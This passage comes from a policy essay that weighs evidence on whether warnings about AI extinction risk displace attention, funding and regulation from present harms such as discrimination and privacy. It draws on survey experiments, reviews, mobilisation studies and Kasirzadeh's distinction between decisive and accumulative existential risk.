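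Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid rules. They also doubt that companies talk mostly about the future. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model unacceptable, and Google took the feature offline. That July, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of all kinds of harm. But such agreements could equally come from a company that speaks freely about future AI in general and keeps quiet about its own failings.

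Companies' responses to actual bills are better evidence than their statements about extinction. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but supported the milder Illinois act. So the warnings did not spare companies from regulation, but companies could still push for the least burdensome version. This doesn't show whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a warning whether or not it is true.

### Whose expertise counts

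Whittaker told Fast Company that the people who first raised specific concerns about AI were mostly women, particularly Black women and other women of colour, and that others found them easy to ignore. Fast Company reported that Google fired one of them, Timnit Gebru, in 2020 after she refused to withdraw a paper on AI's harms. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker answered that these harms are existential for the people who suffer them. She also criticised Hinton for not supporting colleagues who had risked their jobs to object.

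The complaint is partly about fairness to Gebru and others, but it also matters for policy. Someone who has studied welfare software knows what happens when an agency wrongly stops a payment, but if ministers come to see AI mainly as a possible weapon, they will consult biologists, security officials and the developers who can test the models. Civil rights groups know how to sue a lender or lobby a legislative committee, but they have much less access to an intelligence agency.

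Swoboda and colleagues answer that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the extinction statement along with executives. They argue that executives are prominent because they already had money and power, as in other industries. This is a fair answer to the charge that executives speak alone, but a weaker one to Whittaker, because signing a statement does not mean helping to write rules, and few of the signatories had spent their careers working on harm to people who apply for loans or benefits.

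Still, industry can dominate without talk of extinction. It dominated among the outside participants in New Jersey's AI committee when state committees were writing mostly about bias and privacy. Talk of catastrophe changed which outside experts governments sought, but the people whom automated decisions affect were already missing from much of the older discussion.

### Headlines in three experiments

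The most careful test of whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms concerns the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

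One group of participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate risks such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. They then asked participants to rate how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be.

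The existential headlines increased belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the displacement objection held for individual readers, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. The table compares those ratings with the control group's. The last column gives the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

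| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
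| Their impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests that existential warnings distract people from present harms. It narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3, although that study had no British participants. The one clear result showed the opposite, as readers of existential headlines were more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm. In every group of Study 3, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate should not be "either-or".

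This is good evidence against a simple version of the objection, that a frightening headline makes people forget about bias. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage, because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. They also rated each kind of harm on its own scale, so they could rate every harm highly, whereas a finance ministry has to prioritize some harms over others.

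### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence from a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to those who worry about existential risk. Grunewald complained that people on both sides were asserting or denying distraction without looking for evidence, and examined five kinds:

- Policy. Grunewald counted the breadth of Biden's order as evidence against displacement, and the Bletchley summit's emphasis on existential risk as weaker evidence for it.
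- Google searches. Interest in AI ethics and algorithmic bias rose after the warnings of spring 2023. In a statistical model that tried to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally, most effects were close to zero. Interest in existential risk went with less interest in copyright, by 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much a figure normally varies), and with more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, by about the same amount.
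- Followers on Twitter. Critics such as Whittaker and the linguist Emily Bender gained followers at least as fast during and after the warnings as before.
- Grants. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year.
- Environmentalism. Climate change might seem to coexist with older causes such as protecting habitats, but Grunewald suspected that some conservationists do resent the attention it gets.

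Grunewald considered each piece of evidence weak on its own and the statistical model certainly wrong in some respects, since other events could have affected the searches. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so grants awarded in August 2023 could not show a slow change in priorities. The review ends that autumn, before EU negotiators settled the AI Act and long before legislators postponed or repealed any of the rules on automated decisions. Grunewald also came to think the question was not very important, because people who agreed on how large the various risks were would have little reason to argue about distraction.

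Even if two officials agreed completely about the risks, they would still need to know whether a new safety institute would leave the equality regulator short of staff.

### Which harms move people to act

People can worry about a problem without acting on it, so Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, studied action as well as concern. Its plan, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, proposed testing messages in Britain and the United States at a cost of $52,750. In the British trial, reported in March 2026, 3,467 adults were randomly assigned to read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act.

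Environmental harm scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scale is relative, so the 14 probably does not mean 14 percent of people. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The week's news may have affected the results, because the researchers noticed more answers about child safety at the height of the scandal over Grok's sexualised images.

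In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

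Both results count against the idea that the public has come to worry about extinction at the expense of everything else. They also make it harder to explain the new laws by public demand. If so few people will act on a warning of extinction, experts, officials, funders and companies probably did most to get rules on catastrophic risk adopted. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions mainly determine policy on issues the public gives low priority. If displacement happened, it would therefore show up in government offices and draft laws sooner than in a survey.

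### Budgets, staff and deadlines

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) considers the visibility gap alongside Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and concludes that the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention remain an open question. The experiments could not have answered it, because voters may care about biased hiring software as much as ever while the government reassigns the people who would have investigated it or postpones the deadline for employers to check for bias.

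The evidence that exists is scattered, and most of it fits more than one explanation.

| Kind of evidence | What would support the objection | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Regulators of present harms lose money, or miss out on an increase, because a safety body receives it | Britain gave its AI taskforce an initial £100 million and existing regulators £10 million for AI expertise |
| Staff | Specialists in discrimination or privacy move to work on catastrophic risk, and nobody replaces them | Colorado expected its new law on automated decisions to take less than half of one employee's time |
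| Enforcement | Fewer investigations of automated decisions, or longer waits, after officials take up catastrophic risk | Ireland's authority reviewed 25 generative AI products in 2023 and 82 in 2025 |
| Duties and dates | Legislators weaken or delay rules on present harms to make room for rules on catastrophe | The EU delayed its duties on high-risk systems but not those on models, and Colorado dropped its duty to prevent discrimination |

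The British taskforce began as a plan to build up the country's AI capability, so without Rishi Sunak's interest in extinction, the £100 million might have gone to industry rather than the privacy regulator. This weakens what looks like the clearest case of displacement. The Irish figures are evidence against displacement, but a rise in reviews mostly follows a rise in products and doesn't measure how thorough the reviews were. Officials gave other reasons for the changes in the EU and Colorado, mainly missing technical standards in the EU and the burden on businesses in Colorado.

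A proper test would need figures from the same data protection authorities for several years before and after 2023. Researchers could compare authorities in countries that founded an AI safety institute with those in similar countries that did not. They would need each authority's budget, number of staff working on automated decisions, complaints received, cases decided and usual time to a decision. The figures from before 2023 matter because enforcement could be slow long before then, as OQ found when she complained to the authority in Hesse about her credit score.

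Even this comparison could mislead, because a government that founds a safety institute may be more interested in AI generally and spend more on everything connected with it. Researchers would therefore want records of actual choices, such as ministers' diaries, refused budget requests, and internal papers in which officials weighed one AI project against another. If a finance ministry turned down an equality regulator's request and cited the safety institute as the reason, that would be direct evidence of displacement, whereas the institute would probably not be to blame if the ministry cited a general cut in spending.

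### Attempts to join the agendas

Some campaigners have tried to avoid choosing between catastrophic risk and present harms by working together. In February 2026 PauseAI, which campaigns over extinction risk, organised a march in London with Pull the Plug and other groups concerned with existing harms (PauseAI, 2026). About 300 people came, heard from people affected by AI systems, and afterwards discussed what responsible development would look like. A spokesperson for Pull the Plug complained that politicians were giving AI power over people's lives and that "we didn't get any say in it". PauseAI's members can share that complaint whatever they think about discrimination, because they too object to a few companies taking risks on behalf of everyone else.

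AI Now has moved in a similar direction without addressing extinction. In its *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, co-executive director Sarah Myers West describes companies gaining powers that go far beyond profit and reshape society, the economy and politics. She thinks this calls for a different way of accounting for AI's harms. Concentrated power already harms workers who cannot challenge an algorithm, and it also worries people who fear that a few executives will make decisions with catastrophic results.

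Trippenbach and colleagues propose a more calculated alliance. They want campaigners to mobilise people over jobs, relationships and mental health so that AI becomes more important in politics and demand grows for rules on AI's risks in general. Their aims include reducing the risk of extinction. An advocate for present harms could reasonably object that this uses people's worries to pursue a different goal. Parents who march because a chatbot harmed a teenager may get a law on models trained with more than 10^26 operations that would do nothing about the chatbot.

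*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a theoretical distinction between two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the "decisive" kind, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system ends human civilisation or permanently cripples it. In the "accumulative" kind, many smaller harms build up first. Disinformation damages trust, surveillance weakens rights, automated discrimination deepens inequality, and cyberattacks strain essential services. Society could survive each of these harms alone, but they interact, and institutions gradually lose their capacity to recover. Eventually, a shock that a healthy society could have absorbed sets off irreversible failures that spread from one system to the next.

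Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulative view can reconcile seemingly incompatible perspectives on AI risk. On this view, a data protection authority that stops mass surveillance also does a little to prevent an existential catastrophe. A government could then justify spending on privacy even to someone who cared only about humanity's survival.

One objection is that the later steps are as speculative as a machine takeover. Researchers have documented biased lending and disinformation, but not a chain of events leading from them to an irreversible collapse. Societies have also survived long periods of discrimination and propaganda, and recovered from some. Someone who rejects Bostrom's scenario for lack of evidence should ask for similar evidence here.

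Civil rights advocates have a different reason for caution. If discrimination matters because it might help bring down civilisation, then discrimination that poses no such threat matters less. OQ's refused loan did not threaten society, but she still had a right to an explanation. When Whittaker called present harms existential, she was talking about the lives of the people who suffer them, and her claim would hold even if civilisation were secure.

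Regulators also can't tell from the theory where to begin. The drafters of the EU's code of practice left discrimination off their compulsory list. Under Kasirzadeh's account, discrimination could belong on that list if it weakened institutions badly enough. To apply that test, a regulator would need to know how much damage is critical, but Kasirzadeh leaves setting such thresholds to further research.
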